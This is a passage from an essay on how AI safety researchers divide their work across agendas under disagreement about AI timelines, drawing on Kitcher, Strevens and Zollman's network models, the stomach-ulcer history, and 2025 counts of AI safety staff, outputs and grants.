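Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that if a second discovery of the same thing adds little benefit to society, rewarding only the first is an especially good way to divide researchers between programmes. A scientist who expects another programme to make the discovery first has a reason to work where she is more useful.

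*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings can be replicated, and that credit for being first systematically discourages people from checking them. The paper is about science in general, but the objection is important for AI safety. If a laboratory announces a way to detect deception in AI systems, a second team that tests it may do more good than a team with a new idea.

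The desire for credit is also much less likely to spread researchers well in this field than in a race to find the structure of a molecule. Kitcher's chemists eventually find out which method worked, and the people who used it get the prize. Researchers preparing for AI that arrives in 2045 need jobs and reputations now, and these depend mostly on what their colleagues think today. If most colleagues expect AI by 2032, they may reward the same kind of work that everyone is already doing. Success is also hard to recognize, because if no disaster happens, the work may not be the reason.

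### One hundred researchers

The same reasoning applies to timelines. Suppose 100 researchers choose between two agendas. One is useful only if AI comes early, which has a probability of 0.6, and the other only if it comes late, which has a probability of 0.4. An agenda with n researchers produces √n units of useful work, so four times as many people produce only twice as much. If n people choose the early agenda, the expected output is

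0.6 × √n + 0.4 × √(100 − n).

| Early agenda | Late agenda | How this might happen | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Everyone works on the more likely scenario | 6.00 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 people expect early AI, 10 expect late AI, and all work accordingly | 6.96 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 people expect early AI, 40 expect late AI, and all work accordingly | 7.18 |
| 69 | 31 | Everyone agrees on the probabilities and takes crowding into account | 7.21 |

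If everyone works on the early agenda, the hundredth person adds only 0.03 to the expected output. On the late agenda, the same person would add 0.4, about thirteen times as much. It's worth moving people to the late agenda until one more person would add the same amount to either agenda. This happens when the ratio of researchers equals the square of the ratio of the probabilities, (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, or about 69 people on the early agenda and 31 on the late one.

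The gain of 1.21 is large, since the field would need about 144 researchers instead of 100 to get the same output with everyone on the early agenda. But the exact split matters much less than having some people on each agenda. Moving ten people to the late agenda gets almost four fifths of the gain, and any split with 15 to 99 people on the early agenda does better than putting everyone there.

Researchers who follow their own beliefs do very well when they split 60 to 40, but only because that split happens to match the probabilities. If copying leaves 90 people expecting early AI, their output falls to 6.96. The gain comes from people working on different agendas, and disagreement is one way to bring that about. Researchers who all accept the same 60% can do slightly better than the 60 to 40 split by considering how many colleagues already work on each agenda.

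Disagreement may also produce less variety of work than is assumed in the table. In an online discussion about career advice, one participant said that people rarely base decisions on their timelines, and seldom make big changes because of them unless the changes also bring money, status or friends. If that's right, a field whose researchers are split 60 to 40 on timelines could still be split 90 to 10 in the work they do. The same participant preferred people having different timelines to everyone acting on one overconfident assumption, and thought experienced researchers should be willing to advise newcomers whose timelines they don't share.

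The desire for credit could produce a similar spread in this example. If a fixed prize goes to a randomly chosen researcher working on whichever agenda proves useful, selfish researchers who agree on the probabilities will split 60 to 40. If they instead share equally in the value their agenda produces, they will split about 69 to 31, which is the best division.

The case for spreading researchers across agendas depends on diminishing returns. If each researcher added the same amount regardless of how many others worked on the agenda, putting all 100 on the early agenda would produce 60 units, while a 60–40 split would produce 52. Spreading people out would also be a mistake if each agenda needed 80 people to produce anything. Real projects probably fall between these cases, since a handful of people can't make progress and later recruits add less and less. The example also leaves out what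 researchers learn over time, and it applies only to work that people can divide, unlike a pause in AI development that would bind everyone.

### Why people who agree still crowd together

Suppose a researcher accepts the example's 60% chance of early AI and joins the field when it is split 90 to 10 in favor of the early agenda. She would add about 0.032 by working on the early agenda and 0.062 by working on the late one, so she should choose the late agenda even though she thinks early AI is more likely. She should choose the early agenda only if she gives early AI at least a 75% chance, or if she is about twice as good at the early work. In this situation, a rough count of how many people work on each agenda is more useful to her than a precise timeline.

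Motivation is one reason people don't behave this way. In a field where everyone agrees, the 31 people on the late agenda are preparing for something they think probably won't happen. If doubt makes them work as if there were only 28 of them, the field produces about 7.10, slightly less than the 7.18 from researchers who disagree 60 to 40 and all believe in their work. The advantage of coordinating over that field disappears if the 31 lose just over 3% of their capacity. They would have to lose about 22% before the coordinated field produced less than one split 90 to 10 by belief.

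This is the example's best argument for wanting real disagreement about timelines, but nobody knows how much capacity doubters lose, and at odds of 40% it may be very little. Disagreement also has drawbacks, because someone who is wrong about when AI will arrive may give bad advice and plan her own life badly.

Researchers also differ in how much uncertainty and novelty they enjoy. *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2022) starts from the observation that some scientists like to explore while others are happy to follow. An earlier model had suggested that science would do best if everyone explored. The paper argues that this result came from implausible modelling choices, and presents a model in which a mix can help because explorers find promising areas and followers work through them. Researchers can differ in this way even if they agree about timelines, but someone still has to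 be free to follow an unfashionable idea.

Skill is a better reason to stay in a crowded area. Suppose 90 of the 100 researchers have trained in machine learning and would be only half as productive on the late agenda, which needs knowledge of law and institutions. In a 90–10 field, an extra person with the right training adds about twice as much on the late agenda. The loss of skill cancels this out, so nobody should move, even though moving 21 people would help the field a lot if everyone were equally good at both. An outsider therefore can't conclude from a lopsided field that people are copying one another or ignoring crowding.

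The better remedy in that case is to train different people. That takes years, so the balance of skills in 2026 partly reflects what people expected when they chose their degrees. A field whose researchers expect AI soon also tends to train people for quick projects, which leaves it with few who could do slow ones.

Missing information can cause crowding even when everyone is equally skilled and wants to go where they are most useful. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tests this by simulating 500 scientists placed at random on a 35-by-35-unit surface. The scientists chose between an easy project and a hard one, which needed more people but had the same maximum chance of success and the same payoff. Each joined the project whose chance of success she would increase the most, judging only by the colleagues within a certain distance of her.

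When everyone could see everyone else, the model gave results like those of Kitcher and Strevens, and with enough scientists a majority worked on the hard project. When each scientist could see only 12 units away, or roughly 185 of the 500 scientists, most switched to the easy project. Below 7 units, or about 60 visible colleagues, nobody worked on the hard project. A scientist who sees few colleagues thinks the easy project still needs people, which would be true in a small community. The distance at which the switch happens depends on how closely packed the scientists are, so these figures don't transfer to a real field, but researchers who see few of their colleagues would probably err in the same direction.

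People in AI safety seem to lack this information. Ord suspects that those already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early AI and started betting on it, but he says he isn't sure because the full range of work is hard to know. Another reader of his essay also wanted the field to cover a range of timelines but disagreed about which part it was neglecting. The reader thought people put too much effort into solving alignment and too little into slowing AI down, and had seen almost no research on how to solve AI's other problems if AI comes soon.

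A survey could help if it asked researchers what they work on, how long the work will take to produce results, and in which scenarios it would be useful, as well as when they expect AGI. But publishing how many people work on each agenda can lower the field's output if everyone reacts at once. If researchers in a field split 90–10 learn that the late agenda is neglected, and all 90 people on the early agenda switch, output falls from 6.96 to 4.00. They could avoid this by switching one at a time and updating the count after each move, or by each switching with a probability of about 23%, which would move 21 people on average.

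Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individual incentives. Funders are the obvious example, since they see many proposals at once. But TsviBT points out that funders can separately neglect the same slow projects even if they share a completely accurate forecast, because each supports only the few projects at the top of its list. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects, and funders conclude that there are no good ones. To prevent this, funders would have to tell one another what they plan to support, and some would have to support projects lower on their own lists.

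## Whether lasting disagreement helps a field learn

Kitcher's chemists knew from the start how likely each method was to succeed. Most researchers have to find this out by trying, and a field that drops a method stops collecting the evidence that could show the decision was wrong. Disagreement might help in a way that a one-off division of labour doesn't, because people who still believe in an unpopular method will keep testing it.

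### A mistake that lasted thirty years

For decades after 1875, two explanations for stomach ulcers, bacteria and excess acid, each had some support. Several researchers saw bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals, and a few doctors reported curing ulcers with antibiotics. Antacids, which doctors first used for ulcers in 1915, relieved the symptoms. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in it. He concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial explanation.

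Palmer had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly. In 1979, Robin Warren saw it in a human stomach with a stain that laboratories used mainly for nerve tissue. Other scientists still trusted Palmer, so Warren's colleague Barry Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, had been giving his patients antibiotics since 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities fined him.

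It's hard to blame the researchers who believed Palmer, because they trusted a large, careful study over scattered reports. If acid had been the cause, they would have been right. But nearly all researchers in the field believed the study at the same time, which left very few people to discover the mistake.

### Zollman's model

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how this can happen to scientists who reason well. In the model, the scientists know how often an old method works and that a new one works either slightly more or slightly less often, but they don't know which.

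1. Each scientist starts with a random credence that the new method is better.
2. Each uses whichever method she thinks is better and records how often it succeeds.
3. Each sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and updates her credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until everyone uses the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

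Everyone already knows how well the old method works, so the group learns only from trials of the new one. If everyone wrongly abandons the new method, the group can't recover from the mistake.

In an example from Zollman, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two above 50% try it. The treatment is in fact better, but both get a mildly disappointing result. Such a result has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so the chance of getting two here is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All are now below 50%, so nobody tries the treatment again.

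If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen to about 56%. She would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated small groups with different patterns of contact, running each pattern 10,000 times. In a circle, each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. In a wheel, one scientist was also in contact with everyone else. In a complete network, everyone saw everyone's results. When the new method was better, scientists in the circle discovered this most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. Scientists in the complete network were the fastest, and those in the circle were the slowest.

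One person having too much influence does not seem to be the main danger. The complete network did even worse than the wheel, although nobody in it has more influence than anyone else. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people and found that accuracy depended mainly on the number of contacts, not on how unequally they were distributed. After a disappointing result, about four times as many people switched methods in a complete six-person network as in the most accurate one. When only one person was still using the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round if the network was complete.

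Even in this model, having fewer contacts is a disadvantage when the new method is worse. Every network eventually drops the method, so less communication only makes people waste more time on it.

In a 2010 version, which he introduced with the ulcer case, Zollman let the scientists be uncertain about both methods and varied how firmly they held their first opinions. A scientist's starting belief about a method works like a memory of earlier trials. If that belief counts as eight trials, four of them successful, and she then sees eight successes in twelve new trials, her estimate rises from 50% to 60%. If it counts as 800 trials, half of them successful, the same evidence raises her estimate to only about 50.2%.

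Each scientist ran 1,000 trials in every round. When starting beliefs were as strong, on average, as evidence from about 1,000 trials, the circle still did best. At about 3,000 trials, the three networks did almost equally well, and when beliefs were much firmer than that, their order reversed. The complete network did best because its members no longer abandoned a good method after a few bad results and had plenty of information to correct them later. The circle did badly because its members were stubborn and saw little evidence. Many of these groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

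Either limited communication or very firm starting beliefs can therefore protect a good method, but the two together can prevent agreement. Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for researchers to test the options and then gives way to agreement. In his view, ulcer research would have gone better if fewer people had heard of Palmer's study, or if more had refused to believe it. If both had been true, he thought, researchers might still be arguing about whether acid or bacteria cause ulcers.

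### Ten trials

Suppose a familiar treatment works 50% of the time, and researchers drop a new one if it succeeds in four or fewer of ten patients. If the new treatment really works 60% of the time, a field that relies on one such trial has a 16.6% chance of dropping the better treatment.

If three groups each run their own ten-patient trial and ignore the others, the chance that all three drop the treatment is 0.166³, or about 0.5%. Some of this improvement comes from having three times as many patients, so a fairer comparison is with three groups that pool their results and drop the treatment if it succeeds in fewer than 15 of 30 patients. Groups that pool their results this way drop it 9.7% of the time.

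| Arrangement | Nobody keeps the new treatment when it works 60% of the time | Somebody keeps the new treatment when it works only 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One trial of ten patients guides everyone | 16.6% | 36.7% |
| Three groups pool 30 patients | 9.7% | 17.5% |
| Three groups each rely on their own ten | 0.5% | 74.6% |

Separate groups hardly ever all drop a good treatment, but about three quarters of the time at least one of them keeps a bad one. When the treatment is good, there is a 42% chance that some groups will keep it and others will drop it. If they never compare results, the groups that dropped it will go on using the inferior treatment.

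The 0.5% also depends on the groups making independent mistakes. Palmer had over 1,000 patients, so his mistake wasn't bad luck with a small sample. If three teams had used his stain, they would probably all have missed the bacteria. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes every trial of a good treatment fail. The chance that all three groups drop the treatment then rises from 0.5% to about 10.4%, and nearly all of that comes from the flaw. Keeping the groups apart doesn't remove a shared flaw, so they need to use different techniques, as Warren did.

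### How narrow the benefit is

Zollman chose two methods that are extremely hard to tell apart, one that succeeded 50.1% of the time and one that succeeded 50% of the time. Even in batches of 1,000 trials, the better method succeeds in fewer than half the trials in about 46% of batches, so misleading results are very common.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of parameter values. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000 trials, the circle's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time. At 52.5% and above, the circle showed no advantage. At 52.5%, only about 5% of batches make the better method look worse, and both kinds of network nearly always get the right answer.

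Adding scientists also shrank the benefit. At Zollman's original 50.1%, a complete network of 100 people found the better method in 99.12% of runs, and a circle found it in every run. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, almost a hundred times as many as the complete network's 20.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that limiting communication in this model helps only when the methods are very similar, the group is small or each batch of data is small, and otherwise just slows everyone down. They never saw the complete network do better than the circle, so their results don't show that wide communication improves accuracy.

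The first of these conditions makes the benefit even less impressive, because a field loses very little by choosing the wrong method if the two succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. The case for variety is stronger when one method is clearly better but each trial is too small to show it, as in the ten-patient example. Research on AI risk may be in this position, since many of its agendas have few researchers and produce little data.

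Even then, there may be better remedies than hiding results. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers could keep exploring options that look worse, or agree on how much data they need before giving up on one. In the example, a trial of 100 patients would make the better treatment look worse than the familiar one less than 2% of the time. Both remedies prevent a premature decision without anyone "ignoring good data".

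Changing how the scientists behave can also make wide communication an advantage. In later work with Erich Kummerfeld, Zollman found that complete networks did better than circles when the scientists often tried the method they thought was worse. Another study added people who only wanted to push the field towards their own view, and the more connected groups again did better. This second result may matter for AI, where companies publish some of the evidence about their own products, because critics can't correct a biased result if few of them see it.

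Samuli Pöyhönen found a similar limit in a different kind of model, in which scientists search for productive research approaches and differ in how much they learn from one another. In his simulations, social learning and a mix of learning styles helped only when the problem was hard enough. He also added a short delay for anyone entering new territory to the earlier model, in which science did best if everyone explored. With this delay, an even mix of explorers and followers could do better than explorers alone.

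### Copying a better idea or the best one

Zollman's scientists choose between two methods, but a research approach usually combines many choices, such as the question, the instruments and the analysis. Some changes help only when a researcher makes them together. If she tries them one at a time and reverses each one that brings no improvement, she will never find the combination. She has reached a local peak, an approach that no single change can improve, even though much better ones exist.

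In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) simulated groups of 100 agents facing a problem of this kind, with 20 yes-or-no choices that allowed over a million possible approaches. Every few rounds, the agents could copy someone they were in contact with, and in between they tried to improve their own approach one choice at a time. In one group, everyone copied the best approach they could see, while in the other, they picked at random among those that were better than their own.

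The group that always copied the best idea did better at first and usually agreed sooner, but the group that copied several decent ideas ended up with better approaches. Its members explored ideas similar to each one they copied before settling on one. They also stayed accurate as the number of contacts grew, while the first group became much less accurate. Wu therefore suggests copying several decent ideas as a more practical way to keep variety than limiting contact.

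The rule of copying a better approach, rather than the best one, works less reliably if people copy one another in every round. Suppose C is a slightly better approach than B, which is decent. Work on B leads to D, and work on C leads to E, which is better still. If half of the group works on B and reaches D first, everyone may move to D before anyone finds E. A group that copied the best approach would have gone straight to C and then to E. Copying a better approach beat copying the best one in more than 74% of the settings Wu tried, including every setting where agents copied less often than every round.

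Someone who follows Wu's rule helps her colleagues but does somewhat worse herself. In mixed groups, the agents who always copied the best did well early on and later benefited from the others' discoveries. A researcher under pressure to publish this year may reasonably prefer to copy too.

The members of the successful group all followed the same rule and agreed about which approaches were better. They could work in different ways without holding different beliefs.

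Researchers often disagree about what makes an approach good. In *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) gave simulated scientists partly different scoring rules. A group could do better than one with shared standards when about 30% of the elements its members scored were controversial, but only if all the members were in contact with each other and shared the approaches they rejected as well as those they adopted. An approach that one scientist rejected could be what another was looking for, and the second scientist would not hear of it if people reported only their successes.

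This is nearly the opposite of Zollman's advice. A good idea eventually spreads through a circle of people who share the same standards, because each person adopts it and passes it on. If their standards differ, someone who has no use for the idea won't pass it on, and it never reaches the colleague who needs it.

The groups with mixed standards did worse for roughly the first 30 to 40 of the 150 steps. Michelini and Osorio also measured success by how well each scientist's approach met her own standards. That measure makes sense for climate models built for different regions, but less sense for preventing an AI catastrophe, which could happen even if a hundred researchers were each satisfied with their own agenda.

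### Evidence from people

All of these results come from simulations. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six families of models and found similar results in each. Larger teams, slower communication, copying errors, stubbornness and mild distrust of outsiders can all help a group find better solutions by delaying agreement, but the group takes longer to reach them. In one early model, for example, a firm learned more when new employees were slower to adopt its beliefs.

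The review's evidence on people is more mixed. In a 2008 experiment, groups in which everyone saw everyone else's answers did best on problems with one good solution, but groups whose members saw fewer of the others' answers did better on problems with several local peaks. In a game in which players combined ingredients to develop a medicine, no fully connected group got past the limits set by its early discoveries, but more than half of the partly connected groups did.

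In a large 2012 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, by contrast, fully connected groups did best even on complex problems. Smaldino and colleagues explain that the players kept trying different things even though they could all see one another's solutions. A later experiment supports this explanation, since its players noticed what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it.

The explanation is plausible, but it makes the general principle harder to test, because a connected group's failure can be attributed to too little variety and its success to players keeping up the variety themselves. Experimenters would need to measure how varied people's attempts are and how long they stay varied, as well as who can see whom.

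If people do avoid duplicating one another, a field may need less deliberate isolation than Zollman's model suggests. But people also fail to use the differences in what they know. In a 1985 experiment, students choosing a candidate for office each knew some facts that others didn't. They mostly discussed the facts they all had, and the private information didn't change whom they chose. Researchers with different reasons for their timelines could do the same if they kept discussing the few forecasts that everyone has read.

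### Whether a good group needs irrational members

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue that advice for individual scientists and advice for scientific communities are logically independent. They define four criteria of rationality and use them to prove that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and vice versa.

Zollman's complete network and the information cascade both illustrate the first half of the thesis. In the complete network, everyone uses all the available evidence and chooses the method it favours, but the group abandons the better method more often than a less informed group would. The stubborn scientists in the 2010 model illustrate the second half. They give too much weight to opinions they have little evidence for, but the group does well because they keep testing.

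Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt that the second half explains much in the real world. They suggest treating an information cascade as a cooperation problem. In the earlier example, where each private signal is right 60% of the time, the third person in line sees two people adopt a method. If she copies them, she will be right about 63% of the time, compared with 60% if she follows her own signal, but following her own signal lets everyone after her learn from her choice.

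A researcher who cares only about her own accuracy should copy others, but one who also wants the field to get the right answer may well accept being three percentage points less accurate. That choice isn't irrational, and it doesn't require her to overrate her own signal.

A field does better to rely on scientists who test unpopular methods as working hypotheses than on dogmatists. These scientists produce the same evidence as people who are wrongly sure of a method, and they will probably find it easier to stop when the results are bad. People who ignore good evidence can also use the thesis that stubbornness helps a field as an excuse. But in Zollman's simulations, stubborn people helped only if they kept running trials, reported the results and eventually changed their minds.

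### Timelines and the agendas that depend on them

In Zollman's model, scientists' beliefs determine what evidence they get. Zollman points out that if they were passive observers, results about an abandoned method could still reach them. People who forecast AI progress are mostly passive observers in this sense, because companies release new systems and testers publish results regardless of what alignment researchers expect.

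If the whole AI safety field wrongly decided that AGI was 30 years away, new systems would still keep arriving, and if they improved quickly, the consensus would start to look wrong. People might be slow to admit it, but their mistake wouldn't stop contrary evidence from appearing, whereas the belief in Palmer's study did. So these models give little reason to want researchers to keep disagreeing about timelines for the sake of more accurate estimates.

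Some evidence, however, exists only because someone thought it worth collecting. A team that expects AGI soon is more likely to build difficult tests for AI systems or study how much AI speeds up AI research. If nobody expected AGI soon, the field might lack the measurements that would show it was close. Beliefs at AI companies also affect how much they invest, and so how fast AI improves. But a few people with unusual views can build a test that everyone then uses, so the need for such evidence is a reason to have some dissenters rather than a wide spread of views across the field.

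Research agendas fit the model much better. People learn whether a slow approach to alignment works mainly by pursuing it, and a change in timelines can make a field drop it without testing it. Suppose a slow agenda has a 50% chance of working if there are ten years to pursue it and no chance otherwise, and a quick one has a 30% chance either way. The slow agenda is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than a 60% chance of having ten years.

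If everyone puts that chance at 65%, and an impressive new AI system lowers it to 55%, everyone leaves the slow agenda. They have only learned about timelines, and nobody is left to find out whether the agenda works. If their estimates had ranged from 30% to 80%, the same ten-point drop would have led only those who started between 60% and 70% to leave. The others working on the agenda would have continued, and their results would have been available if AI took longer than expected.

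In this example, disagreement about dates keeps both agendas under test without anyone having to work on the one they consider worse. Researchers who agree on 55% could also keep both under test, but only if some of them chose to stay on the agenda they considered worse to help the field learn.

Zollman's scientists get better feedback than alignment researchers do, because they count successes after every round. An alignment researcher can test a method on today's systems, but she may not learn whether it works on much more capable ones until those exist. Smaldino and colleagues warn that the models they reviewed assume a well-specified problem, people who agree on which solutions are better, and shared goals. Research on AI risk often lacks the first two. Two camps could then pursue their agendas for years without producing a result that either would accept as decisive, in which case their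 diversity wouldn't be transient.

Some of the current disagreement may already be of this kind. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views, and many of the experts in Field's survey knew little about the main ideas of AI safety. In Zollman's simulations, the combination of firm opinions and little exposure to the other side's evidence prevented agreement. If the firm opinions are hard to change, the model implies that sharing more results between the camps would help.

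### Whether there is time to agree

Transient diversity helps a field only if the field has time to act on what it learns. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever produces diversity can also do harm by slowing agreement on a successful theory. For about thirty years, doctors treated ulcers less effectively than they could have, but they could still use the right answer when it came. An alignment method that everyone accepts a year after AI has caused a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

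The ten-patient example gives a rough idea of how long a field can wait. Suppose that researchers who rely on one quick trial of a new safety method keep a good one 83.4% of the time. If they work in three separate groups instead, at least one group keeps it 99.5% of the time, but the process takes longer. Suppose also that later work then convinces everyone. The slower route is better if the chance that AI arrives during the extra time is less than about 16%, because 0.834 / 0.995 is about 0.84.

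Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. Spread evenly, that is 4% a year, so the slower route could take about four years longer and still be worthwhile. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years. If that is the deadline, the slower route can take at most about a year and seven months longer. These are upper limits because the calculation assumes that the method is good. If it is bad, the separate groups will often waste time on it.

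People who disagree about timelines should also disagree about how long to keep rival agendas going. Someone who expects AI in three years has reason to want the field to compare its results soon and put most of its effort into whatever looks best, while someone who expects it in twenty can let a promising minority view develop for much longer. Simulations can't be used to settle this disagreement, because a simulated round doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months.

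Variety can still be useful if AI arrives before researchers agree. If they have followed three different agendas, one may work, even if nobody knows which. Kitcher described this benefit, which requires people to work on different things but not to learn from one another. It also requires that whoever builds the AI can use more than one of the methods or pick the right one at the time.

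## Judging whether a field's spread of beliefs is healthy

The health of a field's beliefs depends on how widely researchers' estimates vary, but also on how they formed them. Suppose 50 researchers say AGI will arrive in 2030 and 50 say 2050, but everyone in each group has copied one person. The field contains only two judgements, even though it looks well hedged. A field whose estimates all fall within three years of one another would be healthier, despite having less variety, if many people had separately checked the same strong evidence.

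A funder or research lead could look for trouble with five questions.

| Question | How to check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Are the estimates independent? | Before any discussion, ask people privately for their own impression, their all-things-considered view and whom they rely on | Most people name the same two or three sources |
| Do they respond to evidence? | Record estimates every few months, along with the main results published in between | Estimates move without new results, or stay put after a big surprise |
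| Does the spread show up in the work? | Ask each team when its work should pay off and in which scenarios | People expect different dates but do the same kind of work |
| Can dissenters get funding and jobs? | Compare applicants of similar quality who hold common and uncommon views | Dissenters leave, or present their work as something else |
| Do disputes end when evidence settles them? | Ask both sides to write down in advance which results would change their minds | Nobody can name such a result, or it arrives and nobody moves |

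### Estimates in AI safety

AI safety showed the first sign of trouble in the 2022 survey of forum users, where most of the deference on timelines went to a few people. Users may defer to different people now, and the survey would be easy to repeat.

The best-known forecasters revise their estimates in both directions in response to evidence. In 2025, Eli Lifland moved his date for AGI later, partly because of corrections to a model. In April 2026, he moved his date for an automated coder earlier. In July, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Daniel Kokotajlo published new probabilities for how the world will handle powerful AI next to his old ones. He said the changes were largely a response to a letter from AI company employees published that day, and called all the numbers guesses. Because he gave both sets of numbers and his main reason for the changes, anyone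 can check whether they were reasonable.

But these are a few people who forecast for a living. Most researchers never publish an estimate, and AI Impacts took almost two years to publish the answers to its latest survey. Nobody can use answers that old to see whether ordinary researchers changed their minds after a particular result.

### What the field works on

Answering the third question requires data on what people work on as well as what they believe. According to a September 2025 count of AI safety organisations, about 620 people were doing technical research and about 490 were working on policy, governance and advocacy. Of the technical researchers, 122 were working on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI system) and 100 were at organisations that test AI systems. Only about 14 were in the categories for mathematical theory, provably safe AI and brain-like AI,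 which depend least on today's language models.

A review of technical research from December 2024 to November 2025 gives a similar picture. According to its accompanying notes, *Methodology*, the reviewers sorted about 800 links into research agendas. Adding up the agendas gives these totals.

| Kind of work | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Shaping, monitoring or restraining models without looking inside them | 222 |
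| Interpretability | 202 |
| Tests of what AI systems can do and how they misbehave | 183 |
| Theory | 65 |
| Several AIs together, and whose values AI should follow | 62 |
| General safety work by large AI companies | 54 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 |
| Designs meant to be safe by construction | 13 |

The top three rows contain almost three quarters of the outputs, and most of that work studies or adjusts systems like today's. One interpretability technique, sparse coding, has 44 entries, more than three times as many as all the designs meant to be safe by construction combined. These counts of publications and posts are a poor measure of effort, because a theorist may spend a year on one paper while another researcher publishes five sets of test results.

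Grant data give yet another impression of the field. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave to technical AI safety in 2024. About 68% of that money went to tests and benchmarks, which make up 22% of the outputs in the review. The periods differ and other funders paid for much of the work, so both figures can be right. But a funder who looked only at this donor's grants would badly misjudge what the whole field was doing. The foundation's 2025 call for technical proposals was broader, with about $40 million for 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki.

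### Whether dissenters can stay, and whether disputes end

Several institutions give unusual work a chance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor to AI safety, designed its selection process to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about, even if the others aren't, so one adviser's support can keep a research agenda going. Some research organisations also have several donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's supporters. This protects the organisation if one donor changes its mind, but it may also mean that the donors like the same things.

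Short grants make slow projects harder to finish, even if the funder has no view on timelines. Grants under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance (deadline January 2026) typically last one or two years. Suppose each renewal has an 80% chance of success. A six-year project on two-year grants needs two renewals, so it has a 64% chance of being funded to the end. On one-year grants it needs five, and the chance falls to 33%.

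Entry to the field is also very competitive. By one person's unpublished count, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes in 2026. When so few applicants are accepted, even a slight preference for familiar ideas could keep most dissenters out. Acceptance rates don't show who the rejected applicants were or what they believed, so they are only a reason to investigate whether this is happening.

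There is little evidence on whether disputes end. The 2025 review lists a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but an agenda can become inactive because it failed, ran out of money or lost its one supporter to another job. MIRI, for example, largely gave up technical research for advocacy in 2024 after concluding that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, which is a judgement about the deadline as much as about the research. The reviewers also searched for criticism of each agenda. *Methodology* reports that technical critiques were "somewhat rare", and people can't settle many disputes if they seldom write down what is wrong with one another's work.

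### Too much preparation for early AI, or too little

Toby Ord suspects that the field is betting on early AI, while one of his readers objects that the field does too little to slow AI down. They could both be right, because they are talking about different work. Ord worries that people are dropping books, new fields and other slow projects because AI may come soon. The reader is worried about what happens if AI does come soon, since alignment is then less likely to be solved and extra time is worth more.

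The 2025 count partly supports both Ord and the reader. As Ord would expect, few people work on theory that might take decades. Organisations classed as advocacy groups have about 79 staff, roughly one for every eight technical researchers, which is what the reader would expect. But not all advocates want a slowdown, and some governance researchers study how to bring one about.

The right balance of researchers depends on a person's timeline, so even a perfect count wouldn't settle the argument. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of 100 researchers, an agenda with four times as many people produces twice as much work, and that an agenda for AI that arrives within five years has twice the leverage of one for later AI. With Ord's 20% chance of early AI, the best share of researchers on the early agenda is 20%. With a 50% chance, which is Ryan Greenblatt's figure for automated AI research,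 the best share is 80%. If the field were split evenly, Ord would see too much work on early AI and Greenblatt too little, even if they agreed on who was doing what.

The counts also leave out a lot. The review covers only public technical work, so it excludes policy, misuse and anything unpublished. The count of organisations misses people who work on safety at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. Readers also complained that it left out many Chinese groups and listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI instead of about 18. Its technical list has only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. Over 500 people, mostly at companies, adjust models' behaviour in training, according to the 2025 review's rough estimate. Including them would make the field look even more focused on today's systems.

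Above all, neither source records when a piece of work should be useful or when the people doing it expect AGI. Interpretability research on a 2025 model seems to assume that AGI will come early, but it could be just as useful in 2040 if AI then descends from today's models. A funder could ask applicants on its application form when they expect AGI and how much of their project's value would remain if it came five years earlier or later than that. Applicants might say what they thought the funder wanted to hear, so someone else should collect the answers and give the funder only the totals.

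### Remedies with some support

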